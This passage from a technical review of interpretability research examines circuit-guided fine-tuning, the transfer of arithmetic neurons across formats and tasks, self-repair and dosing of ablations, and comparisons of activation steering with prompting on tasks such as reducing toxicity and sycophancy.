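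Training a random group of heads would help separate these explanations, but the main training results compare the 32 heads only with the full model. In the knock-out test, removing random heads changed accuracy by no more than about 2%, while removing the top-ranked heads cut it by around 70%. That test shows which heads the model uses before training, but a head that contributes nothing to arithmetic then might still learn to contribute.

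### Learning rates that follow causal effect

In *Memory or Reasoning?*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed a more gradual version, Causal Effect Driven Fine-tuning (CEDF), which trains important components faster instead of freezing the rest. The task is mixed arithmetic, such as "(523 − 54) + 172", which the model has to answer without writing out steps.

They first estimated how much each attention head and MLP layer affects the answer, using integrated gradients. If s is a component's estimated effect, its learning rate is

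η × (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min),

where η is the rate that full fine-tuning would use, and s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest effects in the model. Suppose the effects run from −0.2 to 0.8. The component at 0.8 trains at the full rate, one at 0.3 trains at half the rate, and the one at −0.2 doesn't train at all. A component with no effect still trains at a fifth of the full rate, because some components have negative effects.

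The researchers trained small models on expressions with two or three operations and tested them on expressions with four to seven. Every number in these expressions, including the intermediate and final results, was between 0 and 9, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. This table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where "precise tuning" is the method of Zhang and colleagues:

| Method | 4 operations | 5 operations | 6 operations | 7 operations |
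|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 45% | 29% | 18% | 15% |
| Full tuning | 77% | 52% | 30% | 22% |
| Precise tuning | 82% | 55% | 32% | 24% |
| CEDF | 86% | 64% | 45% | 33% |

CEDF also beat full tuning in the four other models tested, but on seven operations its lead in those models was only three to five percentage points, compared with 11 here.

The formula gives nearly every component a lower learning rate than full tuning does, which might explain the gain. Li and colleagues partly tested this by running full tuning at a fifth of the original rate. Accuracy was 73% on four operations and 25% on seven, compared with 86% and 33% for CEDF. A lower learning rate alone is therefore a poor explanation for the gain.

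Uneven learning rates might help even if they didn't follow the causal effects. Shuffling the effects among the components would test this, because the model would train with the same set of rates assigned at random. Li and colleagues don't report this control. They also give no results on unrelated tasks, so it is unclear whether CEDF protects a model's other abilities.

### Finding the token where the reasoning goes wrong

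Both of these methods locate components using short arithmetic prompts. When a model solves a word problem step by step, it is less obvious where to look, because the mistake may come long before the final answer. In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) developed a method for such problems and tested it on four chat models from the Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 families. Most of these models' errors were in logic rather than arithmetic.

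The method, CCA for short, starts by collecting a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. One is the model's greedy answer, and the other comes from sampling. If sampling never gives a solution of the opposite kind, the researchers drop the problem.

They then look for the token that decides the outcome. The simplest choice is the first token where the two solutions differ, but that difference may be trivial. In one problem about absent pupils, the right solution had a comma after "38 are girls" and the wrong one had a full stop. When the researchers gave the model the text up to the full stop, it still reached the right answer.

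Their better method, called branching, goes through the sampled solution one token at a time. After each token, the model finishes the solution greedily, and the researchers check the final answer. If the sampled solution is the wrong one, the deciding token is the first one after which the model no longer reaches the right answer. In the problem about pupils, the model succeeded from "6 girls were absent, but" and failed once the next word was "no". The greedy solution had "the" at that point. This gives one training example, made up of the text before the deciding token, the desired next token ("the") and the undesired one ("no").

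### Choosing components by doubling them

The second stage looks for components that favour the desired token. Prakash and colleagues gave a mask value m, between 0 and 1, to every MLP neuron and to the query, key and value part of every attention head. The mask multiplies the component's output by 1 + m, so a value of 0 leaves it unchanged and a value of 1 doubles it. With the model's weights fixed, they trained the mask to minimise

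−(logit of desired token − logit of undesired token) + λ × (sum of all mask values).

The first part rewards a larger margin for the desired token. The second adds a penalty, λ, for every component that the mask turns up. If λ is 0.01, doubling a component is worthwhile only if it raises the margin by more than about 0.01.

Unlike a knock-out test, this selects components by what happens when the experimenter amplifies them, which is closer to the aim of the method.

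The researchers double outputs only to find the components. In the third stage, they return all outputs to normal and take 50 gradient steps that increase the same margin, changing only the selected components' weights. They keep the version that does best on 400 validation problems.

### What CCA gained, and from which stage

The test used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates and produces 50 versions of each. Prakash and colleagues split the versions of every template between training and testing, so many of the 2,000 test questions are new versions of problems in the training data.

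The table shows accuracy with the branching method. The last column is for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that needs little compute. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to each weight matrix.

| Model | Share of components selected | Original | Only selected components trained | Any component trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59% | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
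| Gemma-2-9B | 0.17% | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.25% | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.44% | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% |

CCA raised the accuracy of all four models by 4.4 to 11.4 percentage points. But skipping the second stage and training any component on the same examples worked about as well. The two versions differed by at most 1.2 points, and each did better on two models. Knowing which components favour the right token therefore added little or nothing to accuracy.

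The choice of token seems to matter more. Branching did better in every model than the simpler method of taking the first difference. In Gemma-2-2B, with only selected components trained, branching reached 52.5%, compared with 44.0% for the simpler method.

The comparison with LoRA provides less evidence about circuits because LoRA was trained on different data with a different loss. LoRA was also a weak baseline in OLMo-2-7B, where most of the learning rates Prakash and colleagues tried made the model less accurate.

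The percentages also make the updates look smaller than they are. A single neuron counts as one component, and so does the entire query matrix of an attention head, although the matrix contains far more weights. In Gemma-2-2B, the mask selected 1.59% of components, which included on average about 180 of the model's 208 query matrices.

Training the selected components did little harm to performance on other tests. Across the four models, scores changed by less than one point on MMLU and by at most 0.3 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Changes on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.0. But training any component did about as little harm, with no loss above 0.6 points on any of these tests.

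The mask may protect other abilities when the training examples are less carefully chosen. With examples from the simpler token method, Gemma-2-9B lost 4.0 points on TriviaQA when any component could change, but only 0.4 when the mask limited which components could change.

Prakash and colleagues did not train a random set of components for comparison. A random set could plausibly have matched the selected one, since training every component did. It might also have learned too slowly to improve much in 50 steps, in which case locating the components would still help someone who wanted to change as few of them as possible. A fair random set would need the same number of query, key and value matrices and neurons in each layer as the selected set, since otherwise it could contain far fewer weights.

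### Training random components instead

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, ran this kind of control on Mistral-7B. For each of five tasks, they found a circuit of 800 components (individual weight matrices) and fine-tuned only those. They compared this with training the whole model and with training 800 random matrices that had the same split between attention and MLP layers.

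On arithmetic, training only the circuit gave better accuracy than training all the weights, but had no substantial advantage over training the random matrices. This supports the suspicion that gains researchers attribute to knowing the circuit can come from training fewer weights.

None of the three methods raised arithmetic accuracy above its starting level, so the experiment is a limited test of whether circuits help a model improve. The researchers were also training the model to keep its performance on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, which conflicted with improving its arithmetic. When they used a larger circuit, training it did work better than training a random set of components.

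Chen and colleagues think that circuits found before fine-tuning go out of date. As they fine-tuned the whole model, the components that mattered for each task changed, especially in the attention layers. This happened even on questions the model had answered perfectly from the start. Someone who freezes everything outside the original circuit may therefore freeze components the model would have come to use.

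To test this, they fine-tuned the whole model, found the circuit in the fine-tuned model, and then trained only the components in that circuit. This worked much better on arithmetic, so the choice of components can matter. But the method can't replace full fine-tuning in practice, because it requires full fine-tuning first.

### Predicting which components will matter

*Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, tries to predict the later circuit with little compute. The researchers fine-tune the model on 1% of the training data at 1% of the normal learning rate. They estimate each component's effect before and after this fine-tuning, then extrapolate the change.

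Suppose one head's effect rises from 0.30 to 0.31 during this trial run, while another's stays at 0.40. If full training goes 50 times as far and the trend continues, the first head will reach 0.80 and overtake the second. The real calculation allows for a changing rate by averaging the rates at the start and at the projected end. It also averages the results across ten different distances, because nobody knows in advance how far training will go.

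They tested the prediction on Mistral-7B in two ways. One trained only the top 20% of individual weights. The other used LoRA and gave larger corrections to the more important matrices. The table shows accuracy on arithmetic with numbers of two to five digits:

| How the researchers chose what to train | Top 20% of weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 15.7% | 71.8% |
| At random | 43.8% | 76.4% |
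| By effect before training | 55.8% | 83.5% |
| By effect after the trial run | 87.2% | 99.6% |
| By predicted effect | 98.8% | 100.0% |

With individual weights, choosing at random beat no selection by 28 points. The third row gained 40 points, but only 12 of those depend on locating the right weights. Without the random row, researchers would have credited all 40 to locating them. The predicted choice added another 43 points with the same number of trainable weights, so training fewer weights can't explain that gain.

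The baseline of 15.7% is surprisingly low, given that LoRA without selection reached 71.8% on the same task. The standard learning rate may have been wrong for full fine-tuning, and a better-tuned baseline could shrink the benefit of random selection. The gaps between the random, located and predicted sets don't depend on that baseline.

On other tasks, choosing weights by their effect before training was not reliably better than choosing them at random. It scored 87.5% on Boolean logic, compared with 88.3% for random choice, and the two methods were within half a point of each other on language tasks.

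The 12-point advantage over random on arithmetic seems to conflict with the earlier finding of no substantial advantage, but differences between the two experiments could explain this. In the follow-up, Chen and colleagues trained only for the target task, without also trying to preserve performance on science questions. They also selected a fifth of all weights instead of 800 matrices, and the earlier study had found that larger circuits do better against random ones.

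Neither paper tests CCA or CEDF directly, but the trial run suggests that both could be improved by choosing components after a little training instead of in the untrained model. This would take almost no extra computation. In the LoRA experiment, that change alone raised accuracy from 83.5% to 99.6%.

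## Tests outside the original task

Researchers usually test an intervention on prompts much like those they used to find its components. A good result there doesn't show that the intervention would work on a word problem, a subtraction or another model. Researchers call all of these transfer, but an intervention can pass one of the tests and fail the others:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
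| Wording | "Pick an integer from 1 to 40" becomes "Choose a whole number between 1 and 40" |
| Notation | "36 + 59 =" becomes a line of Python or a story about apples |
| Operation | Addition becomes subtraction |
| Task | A sum becomes "What month is six months after August?" |
| Model | Llama3-8B becomes Llama3-70B or GPT-J |

Claims of transfer also differ in strength. If the same neurons matter in the new setting, they may still play a different role there. The evidence is stronger if the same edit, with the same neurons and the same dose, has the same effect. If the experimenters have to repeat the search and find different neurons, only the search method has transferred.

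New wording is the mildest test, and an effect that passes it can still be narrow. The effect of zeroing Huang and Liu's neuron carried over to new wordings of the 1-to-40 request, but not to other ranges.

### Sums in symbols, code and words

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested new notation in three Llama models by writing the same calculations as bare symbols, Python code and word problems. For each operation and format, they took 200 problems that the model answered correctly and used half to find neurons and half for testing. In each layer, they used a gradient estimate to narrow the neurons to 2,000 candidates, then patched each candidate and kept the 200 with the largest effects. They looked only at the last position and, in Llama-3-8B, only at layers 16 and above.

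Overlap was measured as the number of neurons on all three formats' lists divided by the number on at least one. It was highest when each list held the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and it fell as the lists grew. Since lists that included every neuron would overlap completely, the fall suggests that the formats share a core of important neurons, along with others that matter more in one format than in others.

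The shared set for addition in Llama-3-8B contained 784 neurons. If it came from lists of 200 neurons per layer, it makes up about a quarter of each list. Three random lists of that size would share fewer than one neuron on average.

Naganna and colleagues then replaced the activation of every late MLP neuron outside the shared set with its average. Keeping roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer brought faithfulness close to that of the full model for addition and subtraction, but multiplication and division needed more. Averaging only the shared neurons quickly lowered faithfulness, while averaging random neurons had little effect. Attention heads and earlier layers stayed intact, so the shared neurons are sufficient only when the rest of the model has processed the problem and passed on the operands.

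One experiment used calculations that the model got right in code or words but wrong in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. For multiplication it corrected 80% to 85%. For division it corrected about 90% when the activations came from word problems, but the results with code varied and got worse as the set of neurons grew. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost nothing.

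Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations in one circuit, not from different circuits, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. In a run that has correctly worked out 36 + 59, the neurons for "ends in 5" and for results near 95 are already active, so copying their activations also copies the answer. The wrong activations in the failed run may still come from earlier components that differ between formats. A useful control is to copy activations from a problem with different numbers and see whether the model gives that problem's answer. They plot the results of such a control but don't discuss them.

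The experiment shows that activations recorded on problems written in code have the same effect on problems written in symbols. This isn't a practical way to correct errors, because an engineer with a correct run in Python already has the answer. She could also ask every question in Python, since Llama-3-8B was right on multiplication 96.9% of the time in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in words.

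They also used the labelling test from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* to check whether the shared neurons follow the same kinds of rule in each format. For addition, 53.9% of the labelled neurons had exactly the same kinds of label in all three formats, compared with 5.2% when the labels were shuffled. For the other operations, the figure was 20% to 25%, compared with less than 3% after shuffling. These results are well above chance, but the categories are broad. A neuron for results from 150 to 180 in symbols and from 300 to 400 in words would count as a match because both labels are result ranges, but an edit meant to produce 158 needs a closer match.

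### From addition to subtraction

Nikankin and colleagues report that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it. Their own comparison suggests a lower figure. They took the top 3,200 neurons for each operation and, for each pair of operations, divided the number on both lists by the number on either. The average was 54%. If two lists share n neurons, this ratio is

n / (6,400 − n),

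which equals 0.54 when n is about 2,240. Two operations therefore share about 70% of their important neurons. A neuron unique to addition has to be missing from all three other lists, so the unique share can't be much above 30%. The 45% is probably the part of the combined list that the two operations don't share.

Some attention heads are also specific to one operation. The circuits for addition and subtraction each have six heads and share four of them.

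Baeumel and colleagues found much lower overlap between addition and subtraction, possibly because they ranked neurons by how strongly their activations depend on particular digits rather than by their effect on the answer. Both results could be right if many neurons matter for both operations but respond to different numbers in each.

A neuron's value vector is the same on every input, so turning up a neuron that directly promotes numbers ending in 7 should promote them in subtraction too, even if the neuron is normally quiet there. But different neurons may support the model's original answer in subtraction, so the experimenter may not know which ones to silence. Du and colleagues had a 61% success rate on subtraction, but they searched for new neurons first, so their result doesn't test whether neurons found on one task work on another.

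### Months, weekdays and hours

The best evidence for transfer to a new task comes from Feucht and colleagues, who compared ordinary addition in Llama-3.1-8B with questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock. For each task, they located the part of the residual stream that carries the answer just after layer 18. They picked the neurons in layer 18 whose value vectors lie largely within that part, and found 28 for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All but one of the neurons for the other three tasks were among the 28 for addition.

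Zeroing the 28 neurons cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons also mattered on prompt templates the researchers hadn't used to find them.

Patching between tasks gave predictable answers. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the residual stream from a sum such as 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the month that corresponds to 14. When they copied it from "six months after August" into a sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114.

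The model gets some questions wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October. When the researchers used the same method to copy from these questions into a sum, the model gave the correct total (here 30) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month, so strengthening the addition neurons would probably not help.

These results come from one model and from questions about moving forward in time. Feucht and colleagues didn't test questions such as "What month is four months before July?"

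### Reuse helps and harms

Reuse also extends to text that doesn't state a sum. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active when the model fills in the year of a journal citation. The model can use addition to predict the year. For example, if a journal's first volume appeared in 1960, volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995.

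Improving a component that several tasks share might improve sums, clock times and citation years together. An edit that forces a chosen answer in one task can also change answers in the others. Two of the 28 neurons in Llama deal with parity, one promoting odd totals and the other even ones. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed just these two on questions about months, probability moved from the right month to its neighbours. Turning up the neuron for odd totals to change a sum from 14 to 15 might also change the answer to "six months after August" from February to March.

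Tests for side effects should include tasks that are likely to use the components being steered. Akhtar and colleagues reported that amplifying arithmetic neurons made a model's poetry worse, but questions about dates and times are more obvious tests. A general knowledge test could miss such damage if few of its questions involve adding numbers.

### Why the numbers stop at 1,000

Most experiments on arithmetic neurons use results below 1,000, because Llama 3 models have a single token for each of these numbers. The limit is 520 in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. When each answer is one token, experimenters can compare complete answers by their logits and need to edit only one position.

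The limit also leaves few multiplication problems, because most products exceed it. Naganna and colleagues had only 2,520 in total, compared with more than 20,000 correctly answered problems for each of the other operations.

Longer numbers would change what an edit does. Suppose a model writes 1,234 as "123" followed by "4". At the first token, boosting tokens that end in 4 favours "124", which changes the tens digit of the full number instead of the units digit. Boosting the range from 150 to 180 favours results from 1,500 to 1,809. The experimenter would have to apply a different edit at each position, and the first edit could affect the second token. Huang and Liu saw such an effect when an edit they had switched off before the first digit still changed the second.

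Some models, including Gemma 2, write every number one digit at a time. They have no token for 158, so no neuron can promote it at a single position. A neuron can still promote "8", but this helps only after the model has written "15". The model also has to account for carries before it writes the digits they affect. To begin the answer to 199 + 1 with a 2, for example, it must already have carried from the units and tens.

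Nikankin and colleagues warn that a similar analysis of models that split numbers into single digits might lead to different conclusions, since the methods people learn at school work on separate digits. Their evidence for many overlapping rules may partly reflect the way Llama 3 splits numbers.

### When later layers cancel an edit

An edit can also have a different effect in a new setting because later components respond differently. Researchers first noticed this in knock-out experiments, where removing an important component often did less damage than expected because others seemed to compensate. They call this compensation self-repair.

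Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of the compensation is there before anyone removes anything. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the margin of the right answer, and a later neuron that reads its output subtracts 1. Removing the first neuron removes both effects, so the margin falls by 2. The later neuron seems to make up for part of the loss only because it no longer receives the signal it opposes. Ahmad and colleagues call a component like this later neuron a counterweight.

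They tested the idea on four chat models that had to judge statements true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed in one fact. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to various values and measured how much 81 later components then contributed. Within the normal range of values, they described each component's contribution by a straight line:

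contribution = baseline + γ × dose.

Of the 81 components, 52 were counterweights (negative γ), 16 reinforced the signal, and the other 13 showed no reliable response. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two other doses fairly well.

The counterweight may therefore cancel part of a steering edit's effect in a predictable way. In the example, an edit that directly adds 3 to the margin raises it by only 2 in total. If a different wording or task makes the counterweight stronger or weaker, the same edit will have a different effect.

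It is too early to conclude that this explains all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and chose the later components based on whether the components' outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Their smaller test on GPT-2 also found counterweights, but only among seven of the ten attention heads they could test.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found opposition between whole layers by comparing the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, each layer's vector tends to point partly against the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If two successive vectors are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the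 next layer adjusted its correction to match.

The next layer cancels some directions almost completely and strengthens a smaller set of others. Two edits of the same size in the same layer could therefore have very different effects. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this unevenness helps explain why steering often needs extreme strengths. It might also explain why Feucht and colleagues had to make the waves in layer 18 ten times their natural size, but nobody has tested this.

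These corrections are particularly relevant to arithmetic because they are more frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation than on most ordinary words. They are absent in GPT-2, a common test model for steering, so an amplification that works there may lose more of its effect in a Llama model.

### Doses outside the normal range

"Setting a neuron to zero" sounds like the same intervention every time, but it can be a small change on one prompt and an enormous one on another. Ahmad and colleagues put such changes on a common scale. Let m be the midpoint between a neuron's activations on a statement and on its partner, and let Δ be the partner's activation minus the statement's. Setting the neuron to a value v then gives the dose

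λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

A dose of 1 is the neuron's natural activation, 0 is the midpoint, and −1 is its activation on the partner statement. These invented values show what zeroing does:

| Activation on the true statement | Activation on the false partner | Dose when set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | −2 |
| 3.0 | 2.8 | −29 |

In the first row, zeroing the neuron removes the difference between true and false. In the second, zeroing pushes the neuron past its value for the false statement, and in the third, far beyond its value for either statement. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses in the experiment levelled off and no longer followed a straight line.

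A neuron's normal range can also change with the task. Its activation might vary between 1 and 3 on bare sums but only between 0 and 1 on word problems. Setting it to 3 would then be normal for the sums but three times the normal maximum for the word problems. An edit copied from one task to the other without checking the range could fail or do damage, even if the neuron has the same function in both.

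### Predicting unreliable steering

Steering vectors don't require a circuit. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for ways to predict when they fail. Braun used 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour, such as whether it would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each set, Braun recorded the activations of Llama 2-7B-Chat on 250 questions, once with each answer filled in, and averaged the differences to get a vector. Braun then added this vector to the model's activations while it answered 500 new questions.

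Braun measured both the average change in the target answer's margin and the share of questions on which the margin moved the wrong way. An average can hide these failures. For example, if steering raises the margin by 1 on 80 questions and lowers it by 1 on the other 20, the average is still a gain of 0.6.

Two measurements of the training data predicted how well steering would work. One is how closely the differences for individual questions point in the same direction as their average. Datasets whose differences agreed more closely with the average had larger average effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. If the differences point in many directions, their average may fit few of them.

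The other measurement is how well the vector's direction separates the two kinds of answer. Braun projected the activations onto that direction and calculated

d′ = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(½(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two averages and σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations. Better separation went with more successful steering.

Du and colleagues applied nearly the same separation measure to neurons. The signal-to-noise ratio they calculated for each neuron equals d′ divided by √2, apart from its sign. Choosing neurons by this ratio worked less well than using a classifier, so clear separation is useful evidence about a neuron but not enough by itself.

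The agreement measure needs adapting for neurons. A single neuron always writes along the same line, so an experimenter would measure whether its activation changes in the same direction from one example to the next. For a group of neurons, the experimenter could compare the whole pattern of changes across examples, as Braun did with the residual stream. Nobody seems to have checked whether such agreement predicts the success of circuit interventions.

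Both measurements predicted success on new questions from the same set. They may predict transfer less well, since activations that separate well on symbolic sums could overlap on word problems. An experimenter would have to repeat the measurements in the new setting.

### A checklist for claims of transfer

- Fix the neurons, the direction of the change and the dose before testing the new setting. If any of them needs adjusting afterwards, report that result separately.
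- Report how well the unedited model does in the new setting, and test problems it gets wrong as well as those it gets right.
- Compare the edit with random neurons from the same layers that are equally active, and with equally influential neurons that have a different label.
- When copying activations from a successful run, also copy them from a run with a different answer. If the model then gives that other answer, the patch is supplying the answer and not just improving the calculation.
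- Count how many examples move the right way, how many move the wrong way and how many change their final answer.
- Measure each neuron's normal range in the new setting, and try several doses inside it before going beyond it.
- Compare the effect that the value vectors predict with the effect on the final logits. A large gap means that later layers are cancelling or amplifying the edit.
- Look for side effects on tasks that may share the components, such as dates, clock times and citation years for an edit to addition, as well as on unrelated text.
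- For arithmetic, include answers longer than one token and at least one model that writes numbers digit by digit.
- In a new model, say whether the same edit worked or whether only the search method did.

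## Comparisons with simpler methods

An intervention can pass all these tests and still not be worth using if a simpler method does the same job. For arithmetic, the obvious alternative is a calculator. A program that copies 226 and 68 out of the question and subtracts them is always right, as long as it copies the right numbers and picks the right operation. By comparison, amplifying attention heads in Llama3-8B only raised its multiplication accuracy from 74% to 80%.

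Rewriting the question in Python may also do better. It gave Llama-3-8B a larger gain on multiplication in Naganna and colleagues' tests, although on different problems. It also doesn't require finding any neurons.

For open-ended text, where the goal may be to make a model less toxic or less prone to agreeing with its user, a calculator doesn't help, and the alternatives to circuit steering are prompting, fine-tuning and ordinary steering vectors.

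### Prompting against steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these methods on 500 concepts. The task was to make two Gemma 2 chat models work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to unrelated requests. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it addressed the request and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

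score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency).

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a fluent and relevant answer that leaves out the concept gets nothing. The table averages the scores over the two layers tested in each model:

| Method | What it does | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction written by another model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
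| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | Trains small corrections to the weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one vector to detect and promote the concept | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | Adds an ordinary steering vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Adds the vector of one learned feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

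Prompting did far better than the other methods on the larger model, probably because larger models follow instructions better. On the smaller model, it only tied with LoReFT. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it changes activations rather than the model's weights. If we count it as steering instead, the gap between steering and fine-tuning disappears, and the methods differ mainly in whether they train their edit.

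None of these methods traces a circuit, so the results don't show how well a circuit-based method would control a model's writing. They do set a standard for judging such a method.

### What later tests changed

Sparse autoencoders scored low partly because of how their features were chosen. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) chose features by their effect on the model's output and nearly tripled the score on Gemma-2-9B. This beat every other activation-based method at layer 31 and reached 90.7% of the best such method's score at layer 20. The layer 20 score would be about 0.57, roughly half of what prompting achieved, if the best method was ReFT-r1 with the score Wu and colleagues reported for that layer.

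Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels by matching features to tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and keeping the 50 best matches. For several forums, steering with these features did about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. Prompting still did better, and its score also rose with the new labels, so some of the improvement may come from simpler concepts. The original list included many obscure concepts that a person would struggle to work into an essay.

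Ordinary steering vectors have improved too. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) compare examples of many concepts to filter out unwanted differences in topic or style. They keep only the part of the vector that lies along directions in which examples of the target concept vary a lot and examples of the others vary little.

The test used training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. An unfiltered vector lost 46% of its score, while the filtered one lost 12%. Selectivity is a major reason to want a circuit, and filtering provided some of it here using statistics alone.

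Their results also show that prompting doesn't always win. The figures are for Gemma-2-9B, with AxBench scored from 0 to 2 and the others from 0 to 100:

| Test | Unsteered | Prompting | Filtered vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench concepts | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| Personality traits | 60.7 | 70.4 | 82.4 |
| Emotions | 23.2 | 76.7 | 89.4 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 79.5 | 71.9 | 92.2 |

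On the last test, the model did worse with prompting than with no intervention. But Xenos and colleagues tuned their method separately for each concept, while the prompt was a short instruction. A more carefully written prompt might have narrowed the gap.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, measuring both the intended effect and side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias and several other things. No method that steers activations had a stronger intended effect than prompting without also having more side effects. When requests were in languages other than English, the intended effect often persisted but the side effects tended to get worse.

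These two results are compatible. Yang and colleagues didn't test the filtered vector, and they drew their concepts from the same kind of list as AxBench, where prompting also beat that vector. Prompting seems better for getting a model to mention something, while steering may be better for traits that are hard to produce on request. Neither study includes a method that traces features from layer to layer.

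### Linking features across layers

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, tested such a method against eight others. CircuitSteer uses ready-made sparse autoencoders at four layers of Gemma-2-2B and five layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To reduce toxicity, for example, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on toxic prompts and on harmless ones, and record which features are active.
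2. On each prompt, link a feature to one at the next chosen layer if both are clearly active and their output vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.10.
3. Score each link by how much more often it appears on toxic prompts. A link present on 40% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones scores 0.30. Keep the 30 links with the highest scores.
4. At each layer, average the output vectors of all the linked features, and subtract a multiple of this average from the residual stream while the model writes.

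The links are weak evidence of a circuit. Two features can be active together and point in similar directions without either one affecting the other, and CircuitSteer doesn't patch features to test for an effect. Saadatinia and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the steering results instead. CircuitSteer converts the circuit into an ordinary steering vector at each of several layers before the model runs.

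The tests covered four behaviours in each model: two types of toxic text, anger, and sycophancy, meaning agreement with an opinion the user has expressed. The table shows the average fall in the probability of the unwanted behaviour. A classifier measured this probability, except for sycophancy, where it was the model's own probability of the agreeing answer. Dashes mean that no tested strength produced a fall of at least 0.02 while keeping perplexity within set limits.

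| Model and test | CircuitSteer | Prompting | Best of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxic web text | 0.113 | 0.053 | 0.119 (ITI) |
| Gemma, toxic comments | 0.072 | — | 0.027 (ITI) |
| Gemma, anger | 0.135 | — | 0.230 (ITI) |
| Gemma, sycophancy | 0.057 | — | — |
| Llama, toxic web text | 0.128 | 0.110 | 0.125 (SAE-SSV) |
| Llama, toxic comments | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.077 (ITI) |
| Llama, anger | 0.091 | — | 0.147 (RepE) |
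| Llama, sycophancy | 0.156 | 0.202 | 0.356 (ITI) |

CircuitSteer is the only method with a result in all eight rows, a consistency that Saadatinia and colleagues emphasise, although its effect on toxic comments in Llama is too small to distinguish from zero. CircuitSteer had the largest effect in three rows, and Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) had the largest in four. ITI uses probes to choose 20 attention heads and shifts their outputs. Like CircuitSteer, it selects particular components, but it doesn't trace how they connect.

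The comparison with CircuitSteer puts prompting at a disadvantage. The Gemma model tested had no training in following instructions. The only steering prompt that Saadatinia and colleagues print asks for a "polite and professional tone" and doesn't mention agreeing with the user. Prompting still beat CircuitSteer on sycophancy in Llama.

The side effects were modest. At a strong setting, accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell by about three percentage points in both models. On GSM8K word problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 80.0%, so it made about 14% more errors.

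### Whether the alignment matters

Saadatinia and colleagues argue that features have to point in compatible directions or they will cancel one another. They tested this by removing the alignment condition and, separately, by steering at only one layer or replacing the learned features with random directions. All versions used the same strength within each model, and dashes again mark perplexity outside the limits:

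| Version | Gemma, sycophancy | Gemma, toxic web text | Llama, sycophancy | Llama, toxic web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.128 | 0.090 |
| No alignment condition | — | 0.088 | 0.093 | 0.073 |
| One layer only | — | 0.057 | 0.193 | 0.090 |
| Random directions | — | 0.062 | — | — |

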